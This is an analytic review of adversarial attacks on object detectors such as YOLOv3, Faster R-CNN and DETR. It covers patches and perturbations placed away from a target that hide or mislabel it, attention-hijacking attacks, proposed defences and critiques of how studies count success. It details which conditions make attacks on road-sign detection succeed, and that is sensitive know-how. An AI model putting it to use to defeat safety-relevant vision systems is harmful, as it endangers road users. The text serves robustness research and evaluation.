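The attacks were also fast. On a gaming graphics card, a vanishing attack took about 0.8 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 1.7 seconds for Faster R-CNN, including the detector's own running time. It changed about 98% of the pixels.

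An attacker with full access to the image and the weights could make these detectors fail almost completely, in whichever way they chose. These results are much weaker evidence about the bench, where the attacker cannot alter most of the image, including the target's pixels. Li and Shafto's success rates under that restriction were far lower on most detectors.

The table also shows that mAP is a poor guide to the kind of failure. Every attack brings it close to zero, but the resulting boxes differ greatly. Chow and colleagues counted the boxes at a range of confidence thresholds and found far fewer than before after the vanishing attack, far more after the fabrication attack, and almost the same number after the mislabelling attacks. The least-likely attack looks stronger than the most-likely one by mAP, although it gave objects the chosen label less often.

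Untargeted attacks can cause different failures on the same detector. In four example photographs, the untargeted TOG attack on Faster R-CNN made the detector miss two cats in one and report false objects in the other three.

Attacks have improved since then and now target newer detectors. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, 2025) describes an attack that still alters the image over repeated steps but also learns where to concentrate the changes. In tests on COCO, it made twelve transformer detectors fail with changes that are hard to see, and it outperformed earlier attacks by up to 83%. This result makes it unlikely that switching to transformers alone would protect an operator from someone who can edit the whole image.

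### What counts as success

To measure control over the outcome, researchers have to look at individual objects. In their later paper, Chow and colleagues define a separate success rate for each attack. For vanishing, it is the share of originally detected objects that no box in the attacked image, whatever its label, overlaps by at least a set IoU. For mislabelling, it is the share that a box with the attacker's chosen label overlaps by at least that IoU. For fabrication, it is the share of images in which the detector reports more boxes than before the attack.

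Li and Shafto describe one test for all three attacks. They start with objects that the detector finds correctly at thresholds of 0.3 for IoU and confidence. After the attack, they apply the same thresholds to see whether it succeeded in "disrupting the target object". If this test is read literally, a mislabelling attack passes whenever the correct detection is gone, whatever has replaced it.

The following table applies these tests to an attack meant to make the detector label a stop sign as an umbrella. The IoU threshold is 0.3 throughout, and there are no other boxes nearby.

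| What the detector reports at the sign | Disrupted? | Vanished? | Mislabelled as intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Umbrella", box in place | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Kite", box in place | Yes | No | No |
| No box | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Stop sign", box shifted to an IoU of 0.2 | Yes | Yes | No |

Two details in the paper suggest that Li and Shafto counted successes this broadly. They presented a mislabelling attack on Cascade R-CNN as a success, although it made the targeted person vanish. They also predicted that untargeted attacks would work better on objects whose boxes already fit poorly, because a smaller shift would push the IoU below the threshold. That prediction makes sense only if a shifted box counts as a success.

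Another of their examples, in which SSD labels an oven as a microwave with a confidence of 0.96, is harder to interpret because they do not give the target class. A random draw from 79 wrong labels would rarely produce one so similar to the original, so microwave may not have been the target. But the high confidence suggests that the attack was pushing towards that label, and they may have chosen the example because it was easy to understand.

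Li and Shafto's mislabelling rates are therefore best read as upper limits on how often the attacker got the chosen label. They have published their code and the altered images, so other researchers could recount the results with a stricter test. Until someone does, the rates are good evidence that an attacker can stop a detector from recognising an object correctly, but weaker evidence that the attacker can choose what the detector reports instead.

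Which count an operator should use depends on what the rest of the system does with the output. A car that stops for any box labelled "stop sign" would have nothing to stop for in the first three rows of the table, but it could still stop in the fourth. The broad count is the closest fit for such a car, although a moving car may still stop after a missed detection in one image. A warehouse camera that counts objects of any kind would be wrong only in the third row. If the operator is worried that an attacker could make a guard look like a forklift, only the first kind of result matters.

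The stricter tests can also miscount. The vanishing test from Chow and colleagues ignores labels, so another object's box can stand in for the missing one. If the detector misses a bicycle but still finds its rider, and the rider's box overlaps the bicycle's enough, the bicycle does not count as vanished. Li and Shafto's test avoids this error by requiring a matching label. It could still fail to count a vanished person who is standing close to another person, unless the scoring software matches each box to only one person.

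Fabrication rates need separate treatment because they are measured per image. An attack succeeds if it adds at least one extra box anywhere in the image, even if the detector still detects every real object correctly. A 90% fabrication rate and a 90% vanishing rate therefore represent very different amounts of damage.

All of these counts also depend on the confidence threshold. Chow and colleagues give a default of 0.70 for their Faster R-CNN, while Li and Shafto used 0.3. An operator who wants to know how exposed a system is should therefore count attack successes at the threshold that system uses.

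## Why altering one part of an image changes detections elsewhere

In most detectors, the output for a stop sign depends partly on the pixels of nearby objects, such as a bench. These detectors process the whole image at once, so the features used to predict each box include information from well outside it. During training, the detectors learn to use that information when it improves detection.

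### The receptive field

An output's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. In a convolutional network, this field grows with each layer. A 3 × 3 filter in the first layer combines a pixel with its eight neighbours. A second 3 × 3 filter combines those results, so its output depends on a 5 × 5 block of pixels. The network also shrinks the image, so filters in later layers cover much more of the original. The cells of YOLOv3's coarsest grid, for example, are 32 pixels wide. One 3 × 3 filter on that grid extends the receptive field by 32 pixels on every side, and five in a row extend it by 160.

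*Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019) reports that in YOLO and other fast detectors, the final layer's receptive field covers the whole image, so changing one part can affect detections elsewhere. The older R-CNN detector, which was much slower and less accurate, ran the network separately on each proposed region, so nothing outside a region could affect its label.

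An object's surroundings help identify it. A small red blur at a road junction is more likely to be a stop sign than the same blur on a kitchen shelf. Training adjusts a detector's weights to lower the loss, which doesn't depend on whether the evidence for a box comes from inside or outside it, so the detector can learn to use both.

Some pixels in a feature's receptive field affect it more than others. In *Carpet-bombing patch*, Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022) designed a patch to disrupt the features of ResNet50, a common backbone. Although the patch was in the corner of the image and mostly changed the features near it, it cut the network's accuracy at classifying whole images from 76.06% to 0.69%. A detector is probably harder to disrupt this way, because each box depends mostly on features near its own object.

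### An elephant in the living room

Altering one part of an image can change detections elsewhere even without an attacker. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut objects out of some COCO photographs and pasted them into others, without optimising anything. In their main example, they moved an elephant around a living room and ran a version of Faster R-CNN at each position. The detector often missed the elephant and once labelled it a chair. At some positions it also stopped detecting a cup or a book, or changed a chair's label to "couch". These changes could affect objects that the elephant did not overlap.

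To see how common this was, they moved pasted objects across 29 images in five-pixel steps and compared the detector's boxes with the original ones. They scored each position by the average IoU of the matched boxes, counting missing and extra boxes as zero. The score fell below 0.5 at 20.6% of positions. When they left out positions where the pasted object covered any originally detected object, the figure was 4.5%. Most of the disruption therefore came from covering detected objects, but some did not. Extra boxes also lower the score, so the 4.5% is not a rate of lost objects.

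Rosenfeld and colleagues consider several explanations. One is that pasted objects have unnaturally sharp edges, and another is that the detector has probably never seen an elephant in a living room. But similar errors occurred when they copied an object to another place in the same photograph, so strange combinations cannot be the only cause. Duplicate removal could also start a chain reaction. If the elephant hides part of a chair and the chair's box disappears, a neighbouring box that the chair's box had suppressed may come back and suppress another. Such a chain would normally start with an overlap, so it is less likely to explain the 4.5%.

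They suspect that the main cause is interference between features, meaning that the features used to label one object also contain information about other things. They tested this on a photograph of a partly hidden cat that YOLOv3 labelled as a zebra:

1. They blanked out everything outside the cat's box, and the label was still "zebra".
2. They also blanked out the pixels inside the box that were not part of the cat, and the label changed to "cat".
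3. They then filled the area outside the box with random noise, and the label changed to "dog".

Only pixels outside the box changed between the second and third steps, so those pixels must have changed the label. This is a single photograph, but it shows the effect clearly. The effect also means that a missed stop sign near an unusual object is not proof of an attack.

### A corner patch that hides a class of objects

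Saha and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this effect. They attacked YOLOv2, the predecessor of YOLOv3, on PASCAL VOC. They always placed a patch of 100 by 100 pixels in the top left corner of a 416 by 416 image, covering under 6% of its area. For each of the 20 classes, they used only images in which the patch overlapped no object of that class, though it could cover objects of other classes.

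The patch started out black. At each step, the algorithm changed the patch's pixels to lower the probability of the chosen class wherever the image contained an object of that class. It stopped when the detector no longer reported the class, or after 250 steps. The attack did not target objectness, because the aim was to make the detector miss real objects rather than report false ones.

| What was in the corner | mAP (%) |
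|---|---|
| Original image | 76.04 |
| White patch | 76.33 |
| Random noise | 76.20 |
| Unrelated object | 75.93 |
| Adversarial patch | 55.42 |

The first three patches made almost no difference, so the drop of about 20 points came from the pattern rather than from covering the corner. The drop in average precision varied by class, from about 35 points for trains and 34 for aeroplanes to 16 for people and 5 for dining tables. Smaller patches did less damage.

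The mAP scores from Saha and colleagues may understate the danger to a real system. Their confidence threshold was only 0.005, so the scores still include many boxes that a car's software would discard.

The attacker does not have to know the exact image in advance. In a second experiment, Saha and colleagues optimised one patch per class on half of the images and tested it on the other half. These patches cut mAP from 76.85% to 56.24%, almost the same drop as before. On KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, their patches of this kind cut average precision from 59.0% to 31.8% for cars and from 51.7% to 34.2% for pedestrians.

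A patch in the corner could make the detector mislabel objects, but this was harder than making them vanish. For each class, the researchers took 500 images without it and optimised a patch to make the detector give that label to everything in the image. They then scored the output as if the false labels were correct, and mAP rose from 0% to 18.61%. This fits Li and Shafto's finding that mislabelling succeeds less often than vanishing.

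### What happens when a detector uses less context

If the corner patch works through context, it should fail on a detector that cannot use distant pixels. Saha and colleagues built such a detector by changing every filter after YOLOv2's sixteenth layer to 1 × 1. A 1 × 1 filter works within a single grid cell, so these layers no longer spread information across the image. The attack did not lower the modified detector's score, which was 59.55% on clean images and 59.57% on attacked ones. This is strong evidence that the attack depends on a large receptive field.

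The modification also lowered accuracy on clean images by about 17 points. Losing information about an object's surroundings explains only part of that drop. Large objects cover many cells, and the modified detector was worse at combining them. Average precision fell from 76.96% to 43.04% for sofas but only from 79.47% to 73.98% for cars. Smaller filters also reduce the network's capacity.

Their proposed defence, Grad-Defense, adapts to the size of each object. During training, it measures how much each part of an intermediate feature map influences a detection and penalises influence from outside the object's box. In symbols, yᶜ is the detector's confidence that the box contains class c, and Aᵏᵢⱼ is the value of feature k at position (i, j). The influence of that position is:

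βᵢⱼ = Σₖ |∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ|

Dividing each βᵢⱼ by the total over the whole map gives shares that add up to 1. The extra loss is the negative of the sum of the shares inside the box, so it is −0.7 when 70% of the influence comes from inside and reaches its minimum of −1 when all the influence does. Training therefore pushes the detector to rely on the object itself.

Saha and colleagues compared this with other ways of training the detector. One was to paste objects into unrelated scenes so that context became less useful. Another was adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set. These are the mAP figures for patches optimised once per class:

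| Detector | Clean (%) | Attacked (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary YOLOv2 | 76.85 | 56.24 | 20.61 |
| 1 × 1 filters in the later layers | 59.55 | 59.57 | None |
| Objects pasted into unrelated scenes | 65.67 | 60.35 | 5.32 |
| Adversarial training, 30 attack steps | 70.47 | 50.47 | 20.00 |
| Grad-Defense | 76.09 | 64.84 | 11.25 |

Grad-Defense had the best score under attack and lost less than one point on clean images. This suggests that, at least on PASCAL VOC, the detector did not need much of the outside influence that the attack exploited. But the patch still lowered its score by 11 points. One likely reason is that the penalty is based on gradients, which describe the detector's response to small changes, whereas a patch changes pixels by large amounts.

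Two simpler defences failed against patches optimised to defeat them. Blurring the image raised the score under attack from 56.24% to 71.53%, but a patch optimised with the blur in place lowered it to 53.25%. A separate patch-detection network was 98.27% accurate at first, but 5.54% accurate against patches designed to fool both it and the object detector.

### False boxes on the patch

A patch can also lower mAP without making the detector miss anything. Suppose a test set has 100 images with one television in each, and the detector finds them all with a confidence of 0.9. Someone then adds a patch to every image, and the detector reports each patch as a television with a confidence of 0.99. The detector still finds every real television, but the 100 false boxes now rank above the 100 correct ones. Precision is therefore at most 50% at every level of recall, and average precision for televisions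 falls from 100% to 50% or less.

In *DPATCH*, an early paper on patch attacks against object detectors, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) optimised a small patch so that the detector would report the patch and ignore everything else. A 20 by 20 pixel patch that imitated a television reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP from 75.10% to 0.98%. The regions the detector considered most often clustered around the patch.

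Labarbarie and colleagues attribute DPatch's success to false boxes on a conspicuous patch, but the results for individual classes suggest that this is only part of the explanation. With a patch that imitated a bicycle, average precision fell from 80.20% to 0.03% for bicycles and from 76.60% to 41.09% for trains. False bicycle boxes could explain the first drop but not the second, because average precision ranks each class's detections separately. The detector may well have also missed real trains, but mAP does not measure how many. Labarbarie and colleagues also point out that DPatch did not keep its pixels within the valid range, so some of its patterns could not appear in a real photograph.

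Saha and colleagues removed false boxes that overlapped the patch before calculating mAP, so those boxes could not lower the score. Their 20-point drop in mAP is much smaller than DPatch's, but it is better evidence that a patch can hide objects elsewhere in the image. Li and Shafto's object-by-object count is also unaffected by false boxes.

### Attention as a direct route

Transformers do not need a stack of layers to carry information across an image. In DETR, a convolutional backbone first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, or tokens. The transformer's attention layers then update each token using information from all the others. Each token has a query, a key and a value, which are three vectors computed from it. The weight that token t gives to token s is:

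aₜₛ = exp(qₜ·kₛ/√d) / Σᵤ exp(qₜ·kᵤ/√d)

Here q is a query, k is a key, d is their length, and the sum runs over all tokens u. The output for token t is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. The formula doesn't penalize distance, so a token in the corner can affect one on the far side of the image in a single layer.

The exponential in the softmax lets one token dominate. With 625 tokens and equal scores, each gets 0.16% of the attention. If one token's score rises by 10 and the rest stay the same, its share becomes e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 624), or about 97%. If that happens for every query, all the tokens receive nearly the same information, and the detector loses information about which objects are where.

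In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) designed an attack that changes the patch so that its key matches as many queries as possible in the first attention layer. They argue that ordinary attacks mostly miss this weakness because the gradient through the attention weights is usually very small, typically about a twentieth of the gradient through the values. Their attack avoids the problem by working on the attention scores before the exponential.

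The experiment tested four versions of DETR on 100 COCO images. The patch was centred 80 pixels from the top and left edges, and the attack was meant to stop the models from detecting any object. To avoid counting effects on the patch itself, the evaluation ignored any box with more than half of its area on the patch. The table gives mAP for a 64 by 64 pixel patch, which covered less than 0.64% of the image. "Dilated" versions use a finer grid of tokens.

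| DETR backbone | No patch (%) | Ordinary patch attack (%) | With the attention attack added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 53.00 | 34.91 | 21.03 |
| ResNet50, dilated | 54.25 | 17.67 | 7.34 |
| ResNet101 | 54.41 | 31.76 | 2.07 |
| ResNet101, dilated | 56.74 | 34.71 | 4.19 |

The paper's headline result, an mAP below 3%, applies only to the ResNet101 version with this patch size. A patch covering just under 0.5% of the image reduced that version's mAP to 3.30%. The ResNet50 version was much less affected, so detectors with the same design can differ greatly in vulnerability.

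Lovisotto and colleagues also checked that attention was responsible. They ran the ResNet101 version on the attacked image but replaced the one targeted token with the same token from the clean image. mAP rose from 2.07% to 48.85%, so almost all the damage from the attention attack came from that token. The same replacement hardly helped against the ordinary attack, which works through several tokens.

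Experiments on image classifiers suggest that distance from a patch may protect transformers less than it protects convolutional networks. With a patch covering 0.5% of the image, the accuracy of the convolutional network ResNet50 fell from 80.6% to 49.0% when the patch was in the corner and to 31.1% when it was in the centre. The accuracy of the transformer ViT-B fell to almost zero in both cases. However, classifiers give one label to the whole image, so this may not hold for a detector's individual boxes.

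Unlike the attack in the bench example, this one tries to hide everything in the image, and its patch is in a fixed place that could partly cover an object. It still shows that a very small alteration can disrupt detection across a whole image.

### Are newer detectors more exposed?

It is unclear whether newer detectors are more or less exposed to attacks through another object, because most recent tests let the attacker change the whole image or cover the target. Many newer transformers use deformable attention, in which each token takes information from only a few points that the network selects. One token can no longer capture the attention of all the others in these models, so the attack by Lovisotto and colleagues should work less well.

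Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, confirmed this on Deformable DETR, where an attack of that type did little damage even with larger patches. They then designed patches that change which points the tokens select. In one version, the first patch redirects attention to a second patch, which contains the pattern that causes the errors. Their attacks reduced average precision to 0% while altering less than 1% of the image. They tested on only 40 images and allowed the patches to overlap objects, so the result is weak evidence about remote attacks.

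In the same study, Alam and colleagues also attacked a detector that combines seven overlapping views of a crowd. Patches in only some of the views disrupted the combined result, because the detector's attention links all seven. Altering about 0.1% of the total area reduced the detector's accuracy score to 0%. Adding cameras may therefore not help if the system merges their features before detecting objects.

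*Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger attack on attention. It scrambled the attention of eight transformer detectors by adding faint noise to the whole image, changing each pixel by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The attack targeted only attention, not the detector's output. It cut the mAP of DETR from 42.1% to 0.97%, while random noise of the same strength left it at 39.9%. On DINO, a newer detector with deformable attention, mAP fell from 56.8% to 1.44%. Deformable attention is therefore still a weak point, but because the noise covered the whole image, these results do not show that an attacker could scramble it by altering only one part, such as a bench.

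A few results make newer designs look safer. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports an attack that hid 89.7% of objects from Faster R-CNN and 77.5% from YOLOv5, but only 59.1% from YOLOS, a transformer detector. The attack chooses the patch's location, which can be on the object itself. It also uses only the detector's scores, so an attacker with access to the model's weights might do better against YOLOS.

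Vision-language detectors, which let a user name the objects to look for, also did well in one comparison. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) tested 26 detectors with noise made using other models. Two vision-language detectors, GLIP and Grounding DINO, lost less than 10% of their mAP, while older detectors generally lost more. GLIP lost 14.85% when the attacker had its weights.

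These low figures may be due more to the attack than to the detectors. In the same survey, DETR lost only 8.01% of its mAP to an attacker who had its weights and could change each pixel by 10 brightness steps. Jayasundara and colleagues removed 97.7% of the mAP of a DETR with the same backbone, using smaller changes and the same number of rounds. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, also concluded that DETR is about as vulnerable as convolutional detectors when the attacker can change the whole image. GLIP and Grounding DINO may be just as fragile against an attack designed for them. None of these studies tested either one with a patch placed away from the target.

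## Measuring success on digital images

The main evidence that altering one object can disrupt the detection of another comes from two sets of experiments by Li and Shafto. They picked the objects at random in the first set, and in the second they picked objects or regions that should make the attack easier. They had each detector's weights and edited the image files directly, so the results apply to an attacker who has every technical advantage except being able to alter the target.

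### Random pairs of objects

Li and Shafto ran pretrained versions of YOLOv3, SSD, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN on COCO's 5,000 test photographs. In each photograph, they picked a target at random from the objects the detector had found correctly. They then picked an object to perturb from the other correctly detected objects whose boxes did not overlap the target's. They skipped photographs with no such pair.

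They altered the perturbed object using the vanishing, mislabelling and untargeted attacks, for 10, 50, 100 or 200 steps, and checked whether the detector still found the target. They ran every test with and without a 0.05 limit on the change to each pixel. Except where noted, the results below are for 200 steps without the limit.

Each combination of detector, attack and step count has 4,000 results, from 20 runs of 200 photographs. A photograph could appear in several runs, but only once in each. Even if all 5,000 photographs had a usable pair, 20 runs would include only about 2,800 different photographs on average. The 4,000 results are therefore not fully independent, and the published margins of error are probably a little too narrow. But all detectors and attacks were tested on the same photographs and pairs, so no detector looks better because it got easier pictures.

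### How often the attacks worked

Li and Shafto show the success rates only in a graph, with an axis that stops at 40%. Their regression tables allow a closer estimate. Each coefficient is a change in the natural logarithm of the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 20%, for example, means odds of 0.25. For vanishing attacks, Faster R-CNN's coefficient relative to YOLOv3 is −2.352, so the odds of hiding a target from Faster R-CNN were about a tenth of the odds for YOLOv3 (e^−2.352 ≈ 0.095).

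Turning odds into success rates requires one known rate, and the standard errors supply it. SSD's vanishing coefficient is only −0.029, so its success rate, p, must be close to YOLOv3's. With 4,000 images for each detector, the standard error of the difference should be √(2 / (4,000 × p × (1 − p))). The published value is 0.048, which corresponds to a p of about 0.32. The other coefficients then give the remaining rates:

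| Detector | Vanishing (%) | Mislabelling (%) | Untargeted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 32 | 16 | 8 |
| SSD | 31 | 21 | 22 |
| RetinaNet | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6 | 3 | 6 |

These estimates are probably right to within a point or two. With a random pair of objects, the attacker could hide the target from YOLOv3 or SSD about a third of the time, and from the other three detectors less than a tenth of the time. Whole-image attacks with the same algorithm made YOLOv3, SSD and Faster R-CNN fail almost completely, so confining the changes to one other object makes the attack much less effective. The mislabelling column probably includes targets that vanished or got some other wrong label, because the success test was broad.

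### One stage or two

Li and Shafto expected one-stage detectors to be easier to attack. A two-stage detector has more loss terms, so a change to a pixel is less likely to push all of them in the direction the attacker wants. YOLOv3 and SSD fit this prediction for vanishing and mislabelling, but RetinaNet, which also has one stage, has rates close to those of the two-stage detectors.

They nevertheless call two-stage detectors "a key defense" and say these detectors withstand all three attacks better than YOLOv3 and SSD do. Their results contradict this for untargeted attacks, which succeeded about as often on Faster R-CNN as on YOLOv3. Only SSD was clearly more vulnerable than the rest.

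RetinaNet weakens the advice further, because its resistance suggests that something other than the number of stages protects a detector. Li and Shafto credit focal loss, which is used to train RetinaNet, but they did not test RetinaNet without it. The backbone or the feature pyramid network, which combines features from several scales, could also explain the resistance. All three resistant detectors use a ResNet-50 backbone with a feature pyramid network, while YOLOv3 uses a DarkNet-53 backbone and SSD uses VGG-16.

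The resistant detectors are also the three most accurate of the five on COCO. Li and Shafto say that accuracy cannot explain the difference in resistance, but five detectors that split this way are too few to rule it out. Someone choosing a detector for a security system would learn more from attacking each candidate than from knowing how many stages it has.

### What made success more likely

Li and Shafto tested ten predictions in all. In the table, "all 15" means every combination of the five detectors and three attacks.

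| Success should be higher for | Result |
|---|---|
| One-stage detectors | True of YOLOv3 and SSD for vanishing and mislabelling, but not of RetinaNet |
| Targeted rather than untargeted attacks | Clearly true only on YOLOv3 |
| Vanishing rather than mislabelling | True on all five detectors |
| More attack steps | True in all 15 |
| Targets with lower confidence | True in all 15 |
| Larger perturbed objects | True in 14, but not for mislabelling on Faster R-CNN |
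| Perturbed objects closer to the target | True in all 15 |
| Target classes that the detector finds difficult | Mixed |
| Targets whose boxes fit poorly (untargeted attacks) | True on all five detectors |
| New labels that the detector already considered likely (mislabelling attacks) | Mixed |

The effect of confidence varies widely. If the target's confidence is 0.4 rather than 0.9, the odds of an untargeted attack succeeding are about 21 times higher on RetinaNet and 7 times higher on YOLOv3. For a vanishing attack on YOLOv3, the odds are only 1.5 times higher. An operator using YOLOv3 therefore can't assume that an object the detector usually identifies with high confidence is safe from attack.

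Increasing the number of attack steps from 10 to 200 multiplied the odds that a vanishing attack on YOLOv3 would succeed by about 4. Across all 15 combinations of attack type and detector, the multiplier ranged from 1.8 for untargeted attacks on YOLOv3 to 9.5 for mislabelling attacks on Cascade R-CNN. Many tests stop at 10 steps to save time, which could make a detector look much safer than it is.

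The most surprising result is that the untargeted attack had 2.2 times the odds of success of the vanishing attack on Faster R-CNN, even though it does not aim at the target. Li and Shafto suggest that robust detectors may fail only when an attack acts on every part of the loss at once. The scoring may also have favored the untargeted attack, since a shifted box can count as a success and only that attack acts on the box loss. The SSD results support this explanation, because targets with poorly fitting boxes were easier to disrupt. A target whose box started with an IoU of 0.6 had about 2.7 times the odds of disruption of one that started at 0.9.

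The two mixed results are less informative than they look. For difficult classes, Li and Shafto write that higher accuracy on the target's class lowered success in five combinations and raised it in four, but their table has only three significant decreases and four significant increases. More importantly, in the regressions, the effect of class accuracy can vary with the target's confidence, and the coefficients Li and Shafto counted describe a target with a confidence of zero. The experiment had no such targets, because it included only those the detector found with a confidence of at least 0.3.

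For untargeted attacks on SSD, the effect of class accuracy on the log odds of success is 4.517 − 7.783 × confidence. At a confidence of 0.3 the effect is +2.2, so targets from classes that SSD detects well are easier to disrupt, but at 0.9 it is −2.5 and they are harder. Faster R-CNN has the opposite pattern for vanishing attacks, so there seems to be no general rule about which classes are at risk.

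The same problem affects the last prediction, that a more likely new label makes mislabelling easier. On YOLOv3, the published coefficient suggests the opposite, but the estimated effect reverses and matches the prediction for targets with a confidence above about 0.56.

Li and Shafto used the usual 5% significance level across dozens of tests, so one or two borderline findings may be due to chance. One candidate is the effect of object size on mislabelling attacks against RetinaNet, which has a p-value of 0.049. The effects of confidence, distance and number of steps are far too strong for the number of tests to matter.

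### Choosing an easier pair

Because an attacker would choose which objects to use, Li and Shafto repeated the attacks with pairs that met up to three conditions: the detector's confidence in the target was below 0.5, the perturbed object's box covered more than a quarter of the image, and the gap between the two objects was less than a quarter of the way across the image. They tested all eight combinations of these conditions, with 200 images for each.

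When a pair met all three conditions, vanishing and mislabelling attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on YOLOv3 and more than 70% on SSD. Untargeted attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time on RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, compared with 6% to 9% for random pairs. A detector that resists attacks on typical pairs can therefore be vulnerable in particular scenes.

These conditions are demanding. A target with a confidence of 0.4 is already close to the 0.3 threshold, so a small disturbance can hide it. A stop sign detected with a confidence of 0.95 would not qualify. The perturbed object must also be very large, such as a parked bus that fills a quarter of the frame. The success rates apply only to photographs that meet these conditions, so they don't measure how often an attacker would find such a pair of objects on a real street. The operator of a fixed camera could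 find out by looking for such pairs in the camera's recordings.

Li and Shafto conclude that the three factors raise success independently. Their regression supports a weaker claim, because it uses only the number of conditions a pair met. Each extra condition multiplied the odds that a vanishing attack on YOLOv3 would succeed by about 3, but one or two of the conditions could account for most of that increase. The random pairs are better evidence that each factor matters, because Li and Shafto tested confidence separately on them and estimated the effects of size and distance while controlling for the other.

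### Altering a square region instead

In the other deliberate experiment, Li and Shafto picked a random target and altered a square region beside it. The square's side was 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the image's width or height, and the gap to the target was 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%. They used 200 images for each of the 16 combinations.

They report vanishing rates of nearly 100% on YOLOv3 and SSD when the region's side was over 50% and the gap under 5%. Only one combination strictly fits this description, a side of 70% and a gap of 1%. In a square photograph, that region would cover almost half the picture. Under the same conditions, untargeted attacks succeeded more than 25% of the time on the other three detectors. This is well below the 60% they reached with low-confidence targets and large objects, which suggests that low target confidence matters a great deal on these detectors.

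In the regression for this experiment, the effect of the square's length on the log odds of vanishing depends on distance. On YOLOv3, the effect is 7.648 − 12.247 × distance, or about 7.04 at a distance of 0.05. Lengthening the side from 0.3 to 0.5 of the image therefore adds 0.2 × 7.04 ≈ 1.41 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by e^1.41 ≈ 4.1. This would raise a 40% chance of success to about 73%.

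The same calculation for all five detectors shows that distance protects some of them much more than others:

| Detector | Odds of vanishing when the side grows from 30% to 50% (gap 5%) | Odds of vanishing when the gap grows from 5% to 10% (side 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | × 4.1 | × 0.51 |
| SSD | × 2.3 | × 0.59 |
| RetinaNet | × 1.5 | × 0.21 |
| Faster R-CNN | × 1.5 | × 0.21 |
| Cascade R-CNN | × 1.7 | × 0.11 |

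Moving the square slightly further away roughly halves the odds of success on YOLOv3 and SSD, but cuts them by about 80% to 90% on the other detectors. An attacker facing one of the resistant detectors would have to place the square very close to the target, where a connection between them is easiest to suspect. The interactions between size and distance are large enough to matter, although a caption in the paper's appendix calls them negligible. Without its interaction term, Cascade R-CNN's figure in the last column would be 0.29 rather than 0.11.

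Li and Shafto argue that this experiment gives stronger evidence of cause and effect because they set the square's size and its distance from the target themselves. That is mostly right, but the square had to fit inside the image, so they discarded photographs in which it did not fit on any side of the target. Almost any target leaves room for a 10% square, but a 70% square with a 1% gap leaves only 29% of the image's width or height for the target. The largest squares were therefore tested on smaller targets near the edge, and some of the effect of the square's size may come from those targets being easier to hide.

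### The price of using a real object

Altering a real object usually works less well than altering a square region of the same size at the same distance. These are the changes in the odds of success that Li and Shafto found when the attacker alters an object:

| Detector | Vanishing | Mislabelling | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | −42% | −46% | −54% |
| SSD | +38% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
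| RetinaNet | −22% | No clear difference | −33% |
| Faster R-CNN | −46% | −53% | −26% |
| Cascade R-CNN | −54% | −46% | −28% |

If a square would hide a target from Cascade R-CNN half the time, an object of the same size at the same distance would hide it about 31% of the time. On SSD, the object would do better than the square, hiding the target about 58% of the time. Li and Shafto do not explain why SSD is the exception.

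One possible reason for the lower success rate is that the altered object interferes with the attack. A vanishing attack has to hide the sign without hiding the bench, and an untargeted attack may mostly disrupt detection of the bench. Altering a square of empty pavement avoids both problems because it contains no object.

The way the experiments measured distance may exaggerate how much less often attacks succeed when they perturb an object instead of a square. Each square was lined up with the middle of the target, so that one whole side faced it. A randomly chosen object could be diagonal to the target, with only a corner nearby and most of its pixels much further away, but the regression treats the two as equally distant. A fairer comparison would place a square and an object in the same position relative to the same target.

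### Tests on newer detectors

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a detector released since 2023. The closest test is *Fool the Stoplight* (Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues, 2025), which attacked YOLOv7 and YOLOv8, released in 2022 and 2023. The researchers put a patch directly under each traffic light, leaving the lights themselves untouched, and optimised it so that the detector would label red lights as green. They chose this position partly because posters often hang on traffic light poles.

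The attack caused stable label changes on four datasets of road images. Pavlitska and colleagues trained each patch on one part of a dataset and tested it on another part, so the attacker did not need to know the exact image in advance. YOLOv7 was slightly more vulnerable than YOLOv8, which they attribute to YOLOv8's better training methods. The dataset that was easiest to attack had only four classes of traffic light. When an image contained several lights, the larger ones were easier to attack.

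This is good evidence that off-object mislabelling still works on fairly recent YOLO models. But Pavlitska and colleagues describe the digital results mainly through examples rather than success rates, so we can't compare them with the 16% for YOLOv3. The patch was also two to three times as wide as the light and right next to it, which favours the attacker. In some datasets, the attack sometimes hid the light or produced false lights on the patch instead of changing the label.

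*Attack Anything* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2024) tested more detectors but let the attacker change much more of the image. It replaced the whole background of COCO photographs with a single pattern and left the objects unchanged. The 19 detectors included several versions of YOLOv5, and none was newer than about 2021. The pattern cut the largest YOLOv5's mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 from 68.9% to 26.1%. It often failed when other objects surrounded the target, such as a phone held in front of people or passengers inside a bus. The attack could not alter those objects, so the detector still had some genuine context to use.

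There is even less evidence for recent transformers. In an August 2026 review of attacks on these detectors, Jayasundara and colleagues describe a patch attack that redirects attention in both halves of the transformer, but the patch sits on the object itself. Their own attack changes the whole image. Neither attack shows how often altering a bench would hide a stop sign from a current transformer.

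### Running a sound test

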